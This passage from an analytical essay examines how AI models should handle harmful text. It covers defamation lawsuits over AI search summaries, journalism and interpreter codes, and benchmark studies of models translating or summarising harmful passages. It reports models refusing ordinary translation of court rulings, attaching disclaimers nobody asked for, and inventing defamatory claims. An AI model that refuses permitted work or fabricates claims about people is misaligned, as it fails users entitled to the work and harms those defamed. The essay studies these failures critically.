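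- If overviews counted as mere search results, the publishers would have nobody to sue for the invented claims, because no third party had made them.

The links to sources did not help Google. German courts already hold magazines responsible for a misleading cover headline if it makes sense by itself, even when the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the cover. The Munich judges reasoned the same way about Google's overview, which gave a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable. They also observed that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its sources.

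The court classified two of the claims, about scams and subscription traps, as opinions, so it then had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation. It gave that freedom less weight than it would have given a human critic's, because the opinions came from an algorithm and expressed no one's conviction, and because offering them was mainly a business activity. Butlin and Viebahn doubt that a model can assert anything at all, but the Munich judges could leave that question aside because they attributed the words to Google.

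The court issued an interim injunction barring Google from asserting or spreading eight listed claims about the publishing house, and seven about its subsidiary, in the way the overviews had presented them. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The order is not limited to Germany, and it awards no damages. The court declined to bar two further claims. One was that the publishers worked with a certain debt-collection firm. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other did not appear in the overviews and was at most a conclusion readers might draw from them.

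### Whether the reasoning covers an accurate quotation

Suppose an overview had instead contained the sentence "One customer writes on a review site that she paid and never received access", and a customer had written exactly this. Most of the court's reasons would no longer apply. Anyone who checked the source would find the claim there, and the publishers could take legal action against the reviewer or the review site. Together with the Federal Court's advice to be cautious about finding adoption, this suggests that an accurate, attributed quotation would probably not count as Google's own statement.

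Google would still not be entirely safe. The order forbids it to spread the listed claims as well as to assert them, and German criminal law covers anyone who "asserts or spreads" a damaging fact about another person that they cannot prove. As an indirect interferer, a search engine might have to remove the quotation after a complaint. Some of the claims in the Munich case, such as the one about paid content that customers could not open, might have come from genuine customer reviews. The judges held that Google had adopted these at least by formulating its own statements from them, in words that the reviews did not contain. An accurate but unattributed paraphrase would therefore be at risk.

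An accurate quotation could lose its legal protection if the reply opens with "Yes". If someone searches for a company's name and "scam", and the reply is "Yes. One customer writes…", the "Yes" is itself a claim that the company is a scam, and the quotation only supports it.

The court was more lenient about implied claims. It refused to ban the conclusion readers might draw from the overviews, because German judges prohibit an unstated claim only if it is factual and the text forces it on readers. Otherwise, a speaker could be liable for any inference somebody might make. Anthropic's rule against false impressions is stricter, since it applies even when the text doesn't force the inference.

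Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal, and no ruling on an appeal appears to have followed by early December. An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court. Its decisions are final in interim proceedings of this kind, so the Munich dispute could reach the Federal Court of Justice only through a full lawsuit. A case from Hamm may get there sooner. Vetrugno notes that a higher court there reached a similar result in May 2026 under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court.

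Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, the Berlin judges thought that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites. The two courts applied different areas of law, so they did not strictly contradict each other, but they made opposite assumptions about what an ordinary reader believes. Neither court relied on experiments, which could test those assumptions.

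### Three American lawsuits

American plaintiffs, too, have mostly sued over statements that a model made up. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary was accurate when he pasted in parts of the complaint, but when he gave a link that the model could not open, it produced a false account in which a radio host, Mark Walters, had embezzled money from the foundation. OpenAI's transformation exception also distinguishes text that a user supplies from text that a user only refers to, though for a different reason.

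In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Walters. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* lists three grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT invents things, would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice. He had also admitted that he suffered no damage. Goldman considers the case so weak that it offers few lessons. Riehl was an unusual reader because he discovered the error within about 90 minutes, and a landlord with no reason to doubt a summary would be a far better witness for a plaintiff.

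Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case against Google. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that an AI Overview included a claim that the state's attorney general had sued solar lenders "including Wolf River Electric". The company was never a party to such a case. It alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, which resembles the error in Munich. It also says that customers cancelled contracts, including one worth $150,000, and estimates its losses at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company is apparently not a public figure, so it would not have to prove actual malice. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed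 the deadline for moving it to federal court. No court appears to have ruled on the libel claim.

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show damage, publication to anyone else, or actual malice. It did not invoke Section 230 in this motion, and it assumed for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams distinguished *Walters* because that court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. At this early stage in Delaware, a plaintiff needs only a claim that could conceivably succeed.

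Starbuck's evidence of malice consists partly of the AI's statements about itself. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, also singles it out as the striking feature of the case. The AI's statements are weak evidence because a chatbot produces an account of its maker's motives by continuing text, the same way it produced the false accusations, and it would not normally have access to records of other users' conversations.

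The two letters that Starbuck's side sent to Google's lawyers are more promising. Google received both before any of the 22 statements appeared. Under American law, actual malice must exist in the minds of the people responsible for a publication, and a letter they read and ignored could establish it. A complaint therefore gives people at the company knowledge they would otherwise lack when a model writes something none of them has seen. The Munich court also relied on the publishers' complaints when it discussed Google's duty to check.

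People who copy an AI's false statement can be easier to sue than the company that made the AI. In a commentary published by the think tank AEI, the author imagines a journalist who puts a chatbot's invented libel into a newspaper article. The author argues that if *Walters* is right, the victim would have poor odds against the chatbot's maker but better odds against the newspaper, because journalists have a duty to verify what they print. The author considers this result sensible, but it is less comforting for the landlord, who might forward an assistant's summary to other property owners without knowing that he has republished anything.

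### Liability and what a model should write

All of these judgments assign responsibility to people or companies after the words have caused harm, and none specifies what a model should generate. Google could obey the Munich injunction by showing no overview for the publishers' names. By the time of the hearing, searches were instead producing a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that appeared in similar contexts. Both responses comply with the injunction, but only the warning helps a customer who wants to know whether the publisher is honest.

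A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would train its assistant to refuse often. Refusing to translate the tenant's letter libels nobody, and she would have little prospect of suing over it. If the assistant translated the letter but softened the threat, defamation law would give her no remedy, because the mistake damages nobody's reputation. That law also wouldn't stop the neighbour from having his threat translated to send to her, because only she would read it. Prosecutors could charge him with making a threat, but his guilt would not settle how the assistant should have handled his request.

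Courts can also reward the wrong precaution. OpenAI's general warnings about errors helped it win in Georgia, although such warnings made no detectable difference in the experiments on repetition and belief. Telling the landlord that "AI can make mistakes" may protect the company more than the tenant. Saying that the only source is one neighbour's post would protect the tenant better, and a court that followed the Munich judges' approach would probably also give that statement more weight.

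Some of the courts' questions translate into instructions for a model. Before it gives an answer with sources, it can check each claim against the page it cites, as the Munich judges said Google could have done. It can avoid beginning with "Yes" when it has found only an allegation. When it relies on an official document, it can name that document, which the magazine in *Dameron* failed to do, so that readers know whose finding they are reading.

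The law leaves much discretion even where it clearly protects repetition. If the neighbour goes on trial for his threats and a prosecutor reads the letter aloud, the fair report privilege lets an American newspaper report all of it, including the slurs and the accusation about the parcels. Editors still decide whether readers need the exact words and whether the tenant's name should appear beside them, and many newsrooms have written codes for these decisions.

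## How journalists, translators and interpreters handle harmful words

On 28 July 2020 *Points West*, a regional BBC news programme, reported that people in a car had deliberately driven into a young Black hospital worker in Bristol and racially abused him. The lunchtime edition mentioned the abuse without repeating it. In the evening edition a white reporter said the slur once, in full, attributing it to the attackers. The presenter had warned viewers about offensive language, and the reporter warned them again immediately before saying it. The victim's family had asked the BBC to report the abuse in full.

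More than 18,000 people complained. The BBC defended the report, then apologised a few days later and told staff to refer every decision about including racist language to the head of their division. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, concluded in *Points West, BBC News* (2021) that the context had not justified the word. It took no further action because the BBC had already responded.

The objection was to the BBC broadcasting the slur, since nobody could have mistaken it for the reporter's own opinion. Ofcom accepted that the word helped to explain why the police suspected a hate crime. But its research had found that viewers consider the word among the most offensive in the language, and that some will not accept it in any context. Ofcom thought that hearing it from a white reporter had probably made the offence worse. The report was also pre-recorded, so senior editors had time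 to choose differently. Viewers did not know what the family wanted, and Ofcom thought that even telling them might not have been enough. A commentary in the New Statesman (2020) also argued against using the word, but treated the case as borderline and open to reasonable disagreement.

### Four questions in newsroom codes

Most rules on harmful words in newsroom codes depend on whether the audience needs the exact wording, whether it is clear whose words they are, whether anyone responds to them, and who will see or hear them.

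The Associated Press, an American news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, has long told its reporters to leave out obscenities unless they are in a direct quotation and there is a compelling reason to print them. It has also asked reporters to put such a quotation in a separate paragraph so that editors at other outlets can easily delete it. The reason is most compelling when the wording is itself the news. In January 2018, many American outlets printed a vulgar word they normally avoid because Donald Trump had reportedly used it to describe African countries. The exact word was less necessary in the Bristol report, since the lunchtime edition had left it out.

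The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) asks American journalists to identify their sources clearly so that the public can judge the sources' reliability and motives. The BBC applies a similar rule to single words. Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict* describes a staff briefing that allowed "terrorist" only with attribution, recommended more specific words such as "bomber" or "gunman", and said "We should not adopt other people's language as our own". According to JNS's *BBC censures presenter for calling Hamas a terror group*, the BBC's complaints unit later ruled against a presenter who had called Hamas a terror group on air. Eric Wishart's *Freedom fighter or terrorist?*, which collects such rules, reports that the Associated Press also prefers describing an attack to labelling it.

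This policy has many critics. Press Gazette's *BBC defends decision not to use word terrorist in Hamas reporting* notes that Hamas is a banned terrorist group under British law, and that ITV News wrote of "terror attacks by Hamas fighters" without attributing the phrase. When a fact is not seriously in doubt, attributing it can suggest that the reporter doubts it. The neighbour's letter threatens to hurt the tenant, so an assistant that called it "what she regards as a threat" would be siding slightly with the neighbour.

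Attribution also doesn't excuse journalists from checking a claim or seeking a response to it. Under the 2014 code, they should verify information before releasing it and make a real effort to let people respond to allegations against them. British broadcasters must similarly justify carrying hate speech or abuse. *Section three* of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code lists "sufficient challenge" among the factors that can justify such material, along with the speaker's status and the audience's expectations. The more harm the material could do, the more justification it needs.

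Under the 2014 code, journalists should consider how far a publication will reach and how long it will last, and private people should have more control over information about themselves than public figures do. The code does not treat legal access to information as an ethical justification for publishing it. A reporter may therefore have a legal privilege to print the accusation about the parcels and still have a good reason to leave it out.

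Members of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) approved a new version of its code of ethics in October 2026, with 93% in favour. The revisions address fairness in reporting allegations, the treatment of hateful content, and machine-generated material, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The drafters had chosen not to use the term "AI", according to the journalism magazine CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). Their August draft made journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used". By that standard, a reporter who copies an AI assistant's summary into an article is responsible for any attribution the assistant left out.

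### Suicide reporting

The World Health Organization's guidance for media professionals, updated in 2023, advises against describing how someone died by suicide, naming the place, or reporting the details of a suicide note. It also asks journalists to avoid prominent or repeated coverage and to tell readers where they can find help. A 2020 review in the *BMJ*, led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, supports this advice. It found that suicides rose by 13% in the period after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, and that when the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. The studies reviewed compare suicide rates before and after coverage, so they cannot completely rule out other causes, but the rise in deaths by the reported method is hard to explain without imitation.

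The newsroom questions about attribution and challenge give little protection when a reporter quotes a suicide note. Readers know that the person who died wrote it, and a critical comment from the reporter does not remove details that someone else could copy. A description of the method is an information hazard in much the same way as a page on how to open the tenant's lock.

The guidance is for people who publish, though, and an assistant could easily misapply it to a private request. Suppose a woman finds her father's last letter, written in a language he never taught her, and asks for a translation. If the assistant omitted parts of it, it would be keeping her father's words from her. It can translate the letter with care, tell her beforehand that it may be painful to read, and offer support. If she later wants to write about her father in public, the advice on methods and notes becomes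 relevant.

### The argument about amplification

Whitney Phillips, in *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), argued that careful, neutral or even hostile reporting can help the extremists it describes. Phillips interviewed about fifty journalists, many of whom had covered the American far right around the 2016 election. An article that quoted a slogan spread it to readers who would never have visited the forum where it began, and treating the people behind it as one side of a debate gave them new standing. Coverage also gave them the attention they wanted, which encouraged others to try similar stunts. Phillips proposed that before covering such material, journalists should ask whether it had passed a "tipping point" by spreading beyond the community that produced it. A report on terrorism coverage in the *Columbia Journalism Review* similarly warns that news can give terrorists the publicity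 they seek and help them recruit.

Paraphrasing or omitting harmful words can hide what the public needs to judge. "Offensive remarks" might refer to a clumsy joke or a call for murder. If reporters describe a politician's abuse only as "controversial comments", he will seem more moderate to voters than he is.

A paraphrase is also harder to check. In December 2021 the BBC reported an antisemitic attack on a bus in London and added that "racial slurs about Muslims" could be heard from inside the bus. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the BBC had mistaken a Hebrew phrase meaning "Call someone, it's urgent" for "dirty Muslims". The audience could not tell from "racial slurs" which words the BBC thought it had heard. If the report had quoted them and identified the point in the recording, a Hebrew speaker could have challenged the interpretation directly.

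Not reporting harmful words also does less to protect people who have already heard them elsewhere. Tom Rosenstiel, who advised the Society of Professional Journalists on its new code, told CJR that the press used to see itself as a gatekeeper but now acts more as an "annotator" of things people have already heard. Phillips's tipping point allows for this, but it is hard to apply because a reporter often has to guess how far something has spread, and the article itself may push it past that point.

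The two arguments are mostly compatible. Phillips gives good reasons to hesitate before passing on a slogan to a new audience, and the bus report gives a good reason to be exact about whatever one does pass on. The conflict is sharp in a newsroom because a newspaper has to settle on one version for all its readers, but an assistant can often avoid it. In a summary for the landlord, it can write that the letter contains racial slurs and a threat to hurt the tenant, and offer him the exact wording if he needs it. He then learns about the abuse without having to read it, and he can still check the description.

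### The interpreter's duty to leave nothing out

The model code that the National Center for State Courts published for American courts in 1995 requires court interpreters to interpret completely and accurately, without additions, omissions or explanations. They must render every statement, even if it seems "obscene, rambling, or incoherent", and preserve the speaker's style. In Australia, AUSIT (2020), the national association of interpreters and translators, also forbids members to soften or strengthen a message. It holds them responsible for transferring the message accurately, but not for what the parties choose to communicate. Under an older AUSIT code, a complete interpretation included derogatory and vulgar remarks, and interpreters were to convey obvious untruths as the speaker presented them.

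The duty is strict because a court acts on the interpreter's words. If a witness swears at a lawyer and the interpreter softens the language, the witness seems calmer to the jury than they were. Even small changes can affect how jurors see a witness. In *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), Susan Berk-Seligson reports playing mock jurors two versions of a Spanish-speaking witness's testimony, one in which the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms of address and one in which the interpreter dropped them. Those who heard the polite version considered the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy.

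To show whose words they are speaking, interpreters also translate a witness's "I" as "I" and call themselves "the interpreter" when they speak for themselves, for instance to ask the witness to repeat a word. In Goffman's terms, this keeps the animator separate from the principal, even if the witness says something appalling. An assistant can do the same in writing by putting its own notes outside the translation and labelling them.

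### When translators may decline

Translators of written documents can usually read the text before accepting the job, so they have a better chance to turn it down. Chu and colleagues rely on this when they cite the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) as requiring refusal. Their example is material on weapon production.

The code contains no such requirement. IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* tells members to stay out of practices that "might favor actions" harmful to the public, the law or the profession. The clause concerns what a translator's work might help someone do, and it doesn't mention weapons or any other type of text. A member who translated bomb-making instructions for a man planning an attack would clearly breach it, but translating the same pages for the prosecution would not, because the work would help a court convict him. Chu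 and colleagues can therefore use the clause to support refusing some clients, but not to support refusing a text regardless of who asks or why.

IAPTI's code gives even less support to the view that a moral person would stop and report the material. It forbids members from disclosing any part of a client's documents without permission, except when *force majeure* makes disclosure unavoidable. The International Association of Conference Translators' *Professional Code* has a similar secrecy rule, which continues after the contract ends. A translator who discovered a plan to kill someone ought to warn the police anyway, and in some countries the law would require it, but these codes treat such a report as an exceptional breach of confidence.

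Other codes are similarly vague about harmful texts. The Italian association AITI's *Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct* (2013) requires members to work in the interests of "peace, security, justice", among other aims, and a translator could cite this to refuse a recruitment pamphlet. *Moral ambiguity* (McDonough Dolmaya, 2011) compared seventeen professional codes to see whether they give translators consistent principles and address the problems translators are likely to face, and found that they fall short. Clearer grounds for declining work tend to concern the translator rather than the text. IAPTI's members should accept only work they can do well, and AUSIT's should decline or withdraw from an assignment if their personal beliefs would make it hard to stay impartial.

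None of these grounds allows a translator to accept a job and then quietly soften the text. If the translator softens a threat, the client won't know that anything is missing, whereas after a refusal they could look for another translator.

### The neighbour's threat in three pairs of hands

Suppose the neighbour goes on trial for threatening the tenant. He testifies in his own language, repeating the worst lines of the letter and insisting that he meant them. The court interpreter translates all of this into English in the first person, with equally strong slurs. She includes the accusation about the parcels even if she is sure it is false. If she softened the threat, the jury might take it for bluster.

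A reporter from the local paper hears her and writes four paragraphs. He quotes the threat because readers need it to understand the charge. He reports that the neighbour used racial slurs but doesn't print them. The accusation of theft is harder to handle. If the defence relies on it, he reports it with the tenant's denial. Otherwise he leaves it out, because the article would link a private person's name to an unproven theft and anyone could find it years later.

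Months earlier, the police had hired the translator to translate the letter. She translated every word and marked the blurred verb as illegible. If the neighbour had come to her first and asked for an English version to push under the tenant's door, she could have refused. IAPTI's clause on harmful practices would have required her to refuse if she had known what he wanted it for.

An assistant can be in any of these positions, sometimes in more than one during a single conversation. The user's purpose for the words is the best guide to which position the assistant is in.

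| What the user wants | Example | Nearest role | What the assistant should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The tenant asks what the letter says, word for word | Interpreter or translator | Everything, with the slurs and the threat at full strength |
| Information | The landlord asks for a summary of the letter | Reporter | The threat and the accusation, both attributed, with the slurs described and the wording available on request |
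| Publication | The tenant wants a notice for two hundred residents | Editor | The fact that someone in the building has received threats, without the slurs or the accusation |

The wording of a request often shows which role the assistant should take. A user who says "Translate this" wants fidelity, and one who asks "What's this about?" wants information. An assistant makes mistakes when it applies the habits of one role to another. If it treats the tenant's translation as a news report, it will remove words that she and the police need. Writing the notice with a translator's fidelity would pass the neighbour's abuse on to everyone in the building. If the tenant says she is about to post the full translation in the group chat, the assistant can offer her a version written for that purpose, though she may reasonably prefer the full one.

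### Where the comparison breaks down

A translator who has doubts about a client can meet the person, ask questions and remember the answers. A model receives similar requests from enormous numbers of strangers, so its decision about one letter is in effect a policy for all similar letters. When a translator declines a job on grounds of conscience, the client can find another in an afternoon, but a widely used model that refuses for the same reason turns away every tenant with such a letter, including those who cannot afford a professional.

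The model also has no editor to review difficult cases. The BBC responded to the Bristol complaints by referring decisions about racist language to senior staff, but an assistant has to answer within seconds, and nobody at the company will read the tenant's letter first. Its developer has to decide in advance how it should handle such cases, through written rules and training. The lack of an editor matters in difficult cases, but less than it might seem, since senior editors had approved the Bristol broadcast too.

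AI assistants also cannot carry out some newsroom duties. A reporter can telephone the tenant for her side, but an assistant that finds the accusation online normally cannot. If the post omits her answer, the assistant can only point that out to the landlord. A newspaper can print a correction for the readers it misled, but an assistant that discovers its mistake in a later conversation cannot reach the landlord, who may already have acted on the summary. The assistant therefore has more reason than a newspaper to get the attribution right the first time.

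The American Translators Association's *ATA Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2023) says that interpreters and translators have "a great deal of power" because the people they serve could not otherwise communicate effectively. In a courtroom, a lawyer or another interpreter who knows both languages may object to a bad translation. The tenant is alone with a letter she cannot read, so she is unlikely to notice if her assistant has turned "I will hurt you" into "you will be sorry". She could ask a second assistant to translate the letter and compare the results, but both models may have learned to soften the same sentence.

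## What models do with harmful text in documents and tool results

Researchers have tested models by giving them hundreds of harmful texts and asking for ordinary work on them, such as translation, but they disagree about what counts as a mistake. Chu and colleagues mark a model down for translating a hateful passage faithfully, while a group working with Switzerland's highest court marks a model down for refusing to translate a ruling that describes a sexual assault.

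### Nine ordinary tasks on 1,357 harmful passages

In a test published in March 2026, Chu and colleagues used ten categories of harmful text from OpenAI's Moderation API, a program that flags text breaking the company's usage policies, leaving out sexual material involving children. An uncensored model wrote 100 questions for each category, the researchers kept 50, and the model answered each one five times. The Moderation API flagged 1,357 of these 2,500 answers as harmful, and the researchers used those as test passages. The passages average a little over 300 tokens, or two or three paragraphs. Because machine-written passages might differ from what people really post, the researchers also compared 184 posts from the message board 4chan with machine-rewritten versions and found nearly the same results.

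They combined every passage with nine requests that they considered harmless in themselves. Three ask the model to translate the passage into traditional Chinese, polish it, or summarise it in bullet points. Three ask for an extension, a story, or an explanation with examples. The last three ask for posts about an invented ethnic group in the passage's style, posts about the same group on the passage's topic, and ways to spread each point in the passage to the public, though this final request is hard to call harmless.

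Each of the nine models produced 12,213 replies, one for every combination of passage and request, and the Moderation API labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. The researchers chose this tool after two people labelled a sample of 600 replies. Its labels matched theirs about 80% of the time, so roughly one label in five may be wrong.

Averaged over the nine tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of harmful replies, at 44.8% of passages, followed by Qwen3 (43.8%) and Vicuna (43.2%). The newest commercial models, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2, had rates of 38.9% and 35.5%. The rates were lower for GPT-4 Turbo (21.7%), Gemma (11.8%), Llama 2 (8.7%) and Llama 3 (4.3%). However, the paper's count of harmful replies per passage implies a rate of about 2% for Llama 3, which would still be the lowest. Newer models have since replaced all nine, and these figures are a poor guide to how the replacements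 behave, because GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

A passage could produce up to nine harmful replies from each model, one per task. Passages depicting graphic violence produced the most, 4.8 on average, and hateful passages the fewest, 0.9.

In a follow-up test, the researchers asked six of the models to translate the 94 hateful passages, and people labelled the replies. When the prompt told the model to check the passage for violations before translating it, the rate fell below 0.05 for five of the six models and from 1.000 to 0.277 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In more than 93% of cases, each model's response matched its verdict on the passage. Chu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise harmful text but often don't check for it unless asked to. They suspect a gap in training, because none of the 500 samples they read from a large public dataset of human preference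 judgements resembled a translation task.

The conclusion is plausible, but the instruction to check for violations also hints at what the model should do if it finds one. The same check could instead lead a model to translate the passage and add a warning.

### Two readings of the same figures

Chu and colleagues treat a reply as harmful if it contains harmful text, no matter who wrote that text. By their standard, every rate in the table should be zero. OpenAI's exception for text the user supplies often requires a reply that Chu and colleagues count as a failure.

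| Task | Share of passages with a harmful reply | How such a reply looks under OpenAI's exception |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | 0.512 | Usually correct |
| Summarising | 0.400 | Usually correct, though a good summary may describe abuse without repeating it |
| Explaining with examples | 0.352 | Wrong if the examples add something harmful |
| Writing a story | 0.325 | Outside the exception, and acceptable only if the story would be |
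| Polishing | 0.319 | Correct for grammar, wrong if a threat becomes more frightening or instructions become clearer |
| Extending | 0.268 | Wrong if the additions are harmful |
| Suggesting ways to spread it | 0.145 | Wrong |
| Writing posts in its style | 0.095 | Wrong |
| Writing posts on its topic | 0.071 | Wrong |

On the second reading, the pattern is fairly reassuring. The rates are highest where the model only reproduces what the user supplied, and lowest where it would have to write new hateful text. The low rates do not prove that models refused, because a model could also have written pleasant posts about the invented ethnic group, which both standards allow.

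One result is bad under either standard. When asked for new posts in the same style, Gemini-3-Pro gave harmful replies for 41.4% of the passages, which isn't apparent from the average of 9.5%. The model had apparently written much of this material itself, since its replies scored only 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely they followed the supplied passage.

For 49% of the passages that models were asked to translate, the Moderation API flagged nothing. An accurate translation of a harmful passage should also be harmful, so the unflagged replies must include refusals, softened translations or harmful translations that the tool missed. The paper does not give the number of each. Anyone who wants models to follow OpenAI's exception would need those numbers, because refusals and softened translations are both errors by that standard.

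Some evidence suggests that the Moderation API missed many harmful replies. In the follow-up, people judged that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced harmful translations of all 94 hateful passages. In the main test, the API flagged, on average, only 1.3 of the model's nine replies to each hateful passage. If it had caught every translation, the other eight tasks together would account for only 0.3 flagged replies per passage. The prompts differed slightly between the two tests, but a simpler explanation is that the API overlooked hateful text, perhaps because the translations were in Chinese. Hate may therefore rank last among the ten categories as much because of the API's errors as because of the models' behavior.

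The categories also fit the paper's argument loosely. Its lead example is a user who wants a bomb manual translated, but none of the ten categories covers making weapons. The closest is instructions for self-harm, which produced 2.0 harmful replies per passage, fewer than half as many as graphic violence. The difference was much larger for Gemini-3-Pro, at 0.6 against 7.2. Instructions are just as usable however they are framed, so a model that has to be laxer about one of the two should be laxer about descriptions of violence. Even so, GPT-5.2 gave 2.9 harmful replies per passage of self-harm instructions, and such a text may endanger the person asking for help with it.

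*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, also from March 2026, scores translation the opposite way. It counts refusing to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home as an error. It leaves rephrasing out of its harmless tasks because a request to make a call for bombing civilians more persuasive is itself harmful. This is close to the distinction between translating and polishing in OpenAI's rules. But the paper's translation example is an easy case because translating a question doesn't give anyone the answer, whereas the passages in the test by Chu and colleagues are answers.

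### Refusals in courts and content moderation

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use AI models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries in languages they already know. Criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add warnings nobody asked for. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

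The researchers searched more than 15,000 public rulings and selected 100 of the most severe passages, most of them about sexual offences. They needed each passage in German, French, Italian and English. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of them, so the researchers used one with weak safeguards to prepare the test. They then sent 15,600 translation and summary requests to each of five openly available models. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each reply was a refusal or included a disclaimer.

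| Model | Refused to translate | Refused to summarise | Added a disclaimer to a translation | Added a disclaimer to a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS | 7.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 8.2% |

Qwen3 did best in the Swiss test because it always did the work without comment. In the test by Chu and colleagues, another Qwen3 model gave harmful translations of 95.6% of the passages, the highest rate. Llama 3 was the safest model by that test's measure, but Llama 3.3 was one of only two models that regularly refused in the Swiss test. The versions and passages differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how much a model's reputation can depend on the standard its testers chose.

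Wuhrmann and colleagues warn that their rates apply to unusually severe passages, not to a court's routine work. They also accept that refusing such material is expected behaviour outside criminal law. Some of GPT-OSS's refusals may even follow a rule, because the exception set by its developer, OpenAI, does not cover sexual content involving minors. A model may not reliably distinguish such content from a court's account of a crime against a child.

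The refusals were also inconsistent. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations into German. Sending the same request again sometimes changed the outcome, and chance accounted for about 27% of the variation in how the models responded. A clerk who receives a refusal therefore can't tell whether the passage, the language or chance caused it.

Gemma 4 almost never refused to translate, but it attached a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, a problem that counting refusals alone would have missed. Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that court staff may see such comments as attempts to influence how they view a case.

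In the paper's own example, the summaries also present a reported account as fact, a subtler problem that the test does not score. The German passage begins "Schliesslich habe A.", and the verb form *habe* marks what follows as somebody's account, such as the prosecution's or a lower court's. One model's English summary opens by calling the events a horrific act of sexual abuse, then recounts them as fact. Another summary, which the paper presents as clean and faithful, leaves out that judgment but still begins by stating as fact that A. was alone with his daughter. A. could object to both summaries if he disputes the account.

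The test also does not measure whether a reply softened its source. The researchers tried to have the AI judges score this, but dropped the measure because the judges disagreed so often. The test would therefore miss a translation that turned an assault into an "incident", since this is neither a refusal nor a disclaimer, and it is the error the tenant is least able to notice.

Content moderators also need toxic text translated, because a platform may have a good filter for English and none for Malayalam. It can then translate posts into English and filter the translations. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta and two universities, compared this approach with filtering posts in their original language. Translation worked better in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language filters had been trained on a different kind of text, but in only three of the seven languages that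 had filters trained on the same kind.

But Llama 3.1, one of the translation models, refused some of the posts, which left the English filter with nothing to check. After the researchers trained the model further on translation examples, it refused less often in every language. They checked by hand a sample of posts that the original model had apparently refused, and the retrained model had translated all of them. Detection of toxic posts improved in 11 of 17 languages, though it could get worse in languages with little text online. The drop in refusals suggests that many refusals come from general safety training that includes few examples of translation, and that a model can learn to treat translation as a separate task.

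Other studies report refusal rates that vary widely with the model and the task:

- GPT-4o-mini wrongly refused 11.78% of requests to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language, according to *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026). The model was refusing to make the posts less harmful.
- Llama 2 refused to grade 4.97% of the translations in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), because the original social media posts contained swear words. Most of the writers were swearing about an event and not at a person.
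- GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of ordinary sentences in *MultiSlav* (2025), and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. One model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish but blocked the same sentence in Czech.

Even a rate below one percent can matter to a news agency that translates thousands of sentences a day, since the missing sentences will tend to be the ones about killings, drugs and explosions.

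Refusals can also shift distressing work back to people. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report in *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* that a single official and fewer than a thousand volunteers were moderating harmful posts about suicide in South Korea. To test whether AI models could help, they collected 452 online posts and had GPT-4 translate them into English. A model that refused to read or translate such posts would leave more of them to the volunteers.

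Earlier research on machine translation also studied the reverse error, in which a translation contains toxic words that the original did not. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which covers 200 languages, examines this error under the name "added toxicity". If a translation added a slur to the neighbour's letter, the police might suspect him of a hate crime he did not commit. A safety filter that checks only whether a translation contains slurs cannot tell an added slur from one that the neighbour wrote.

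### Pasted text and fetched pages

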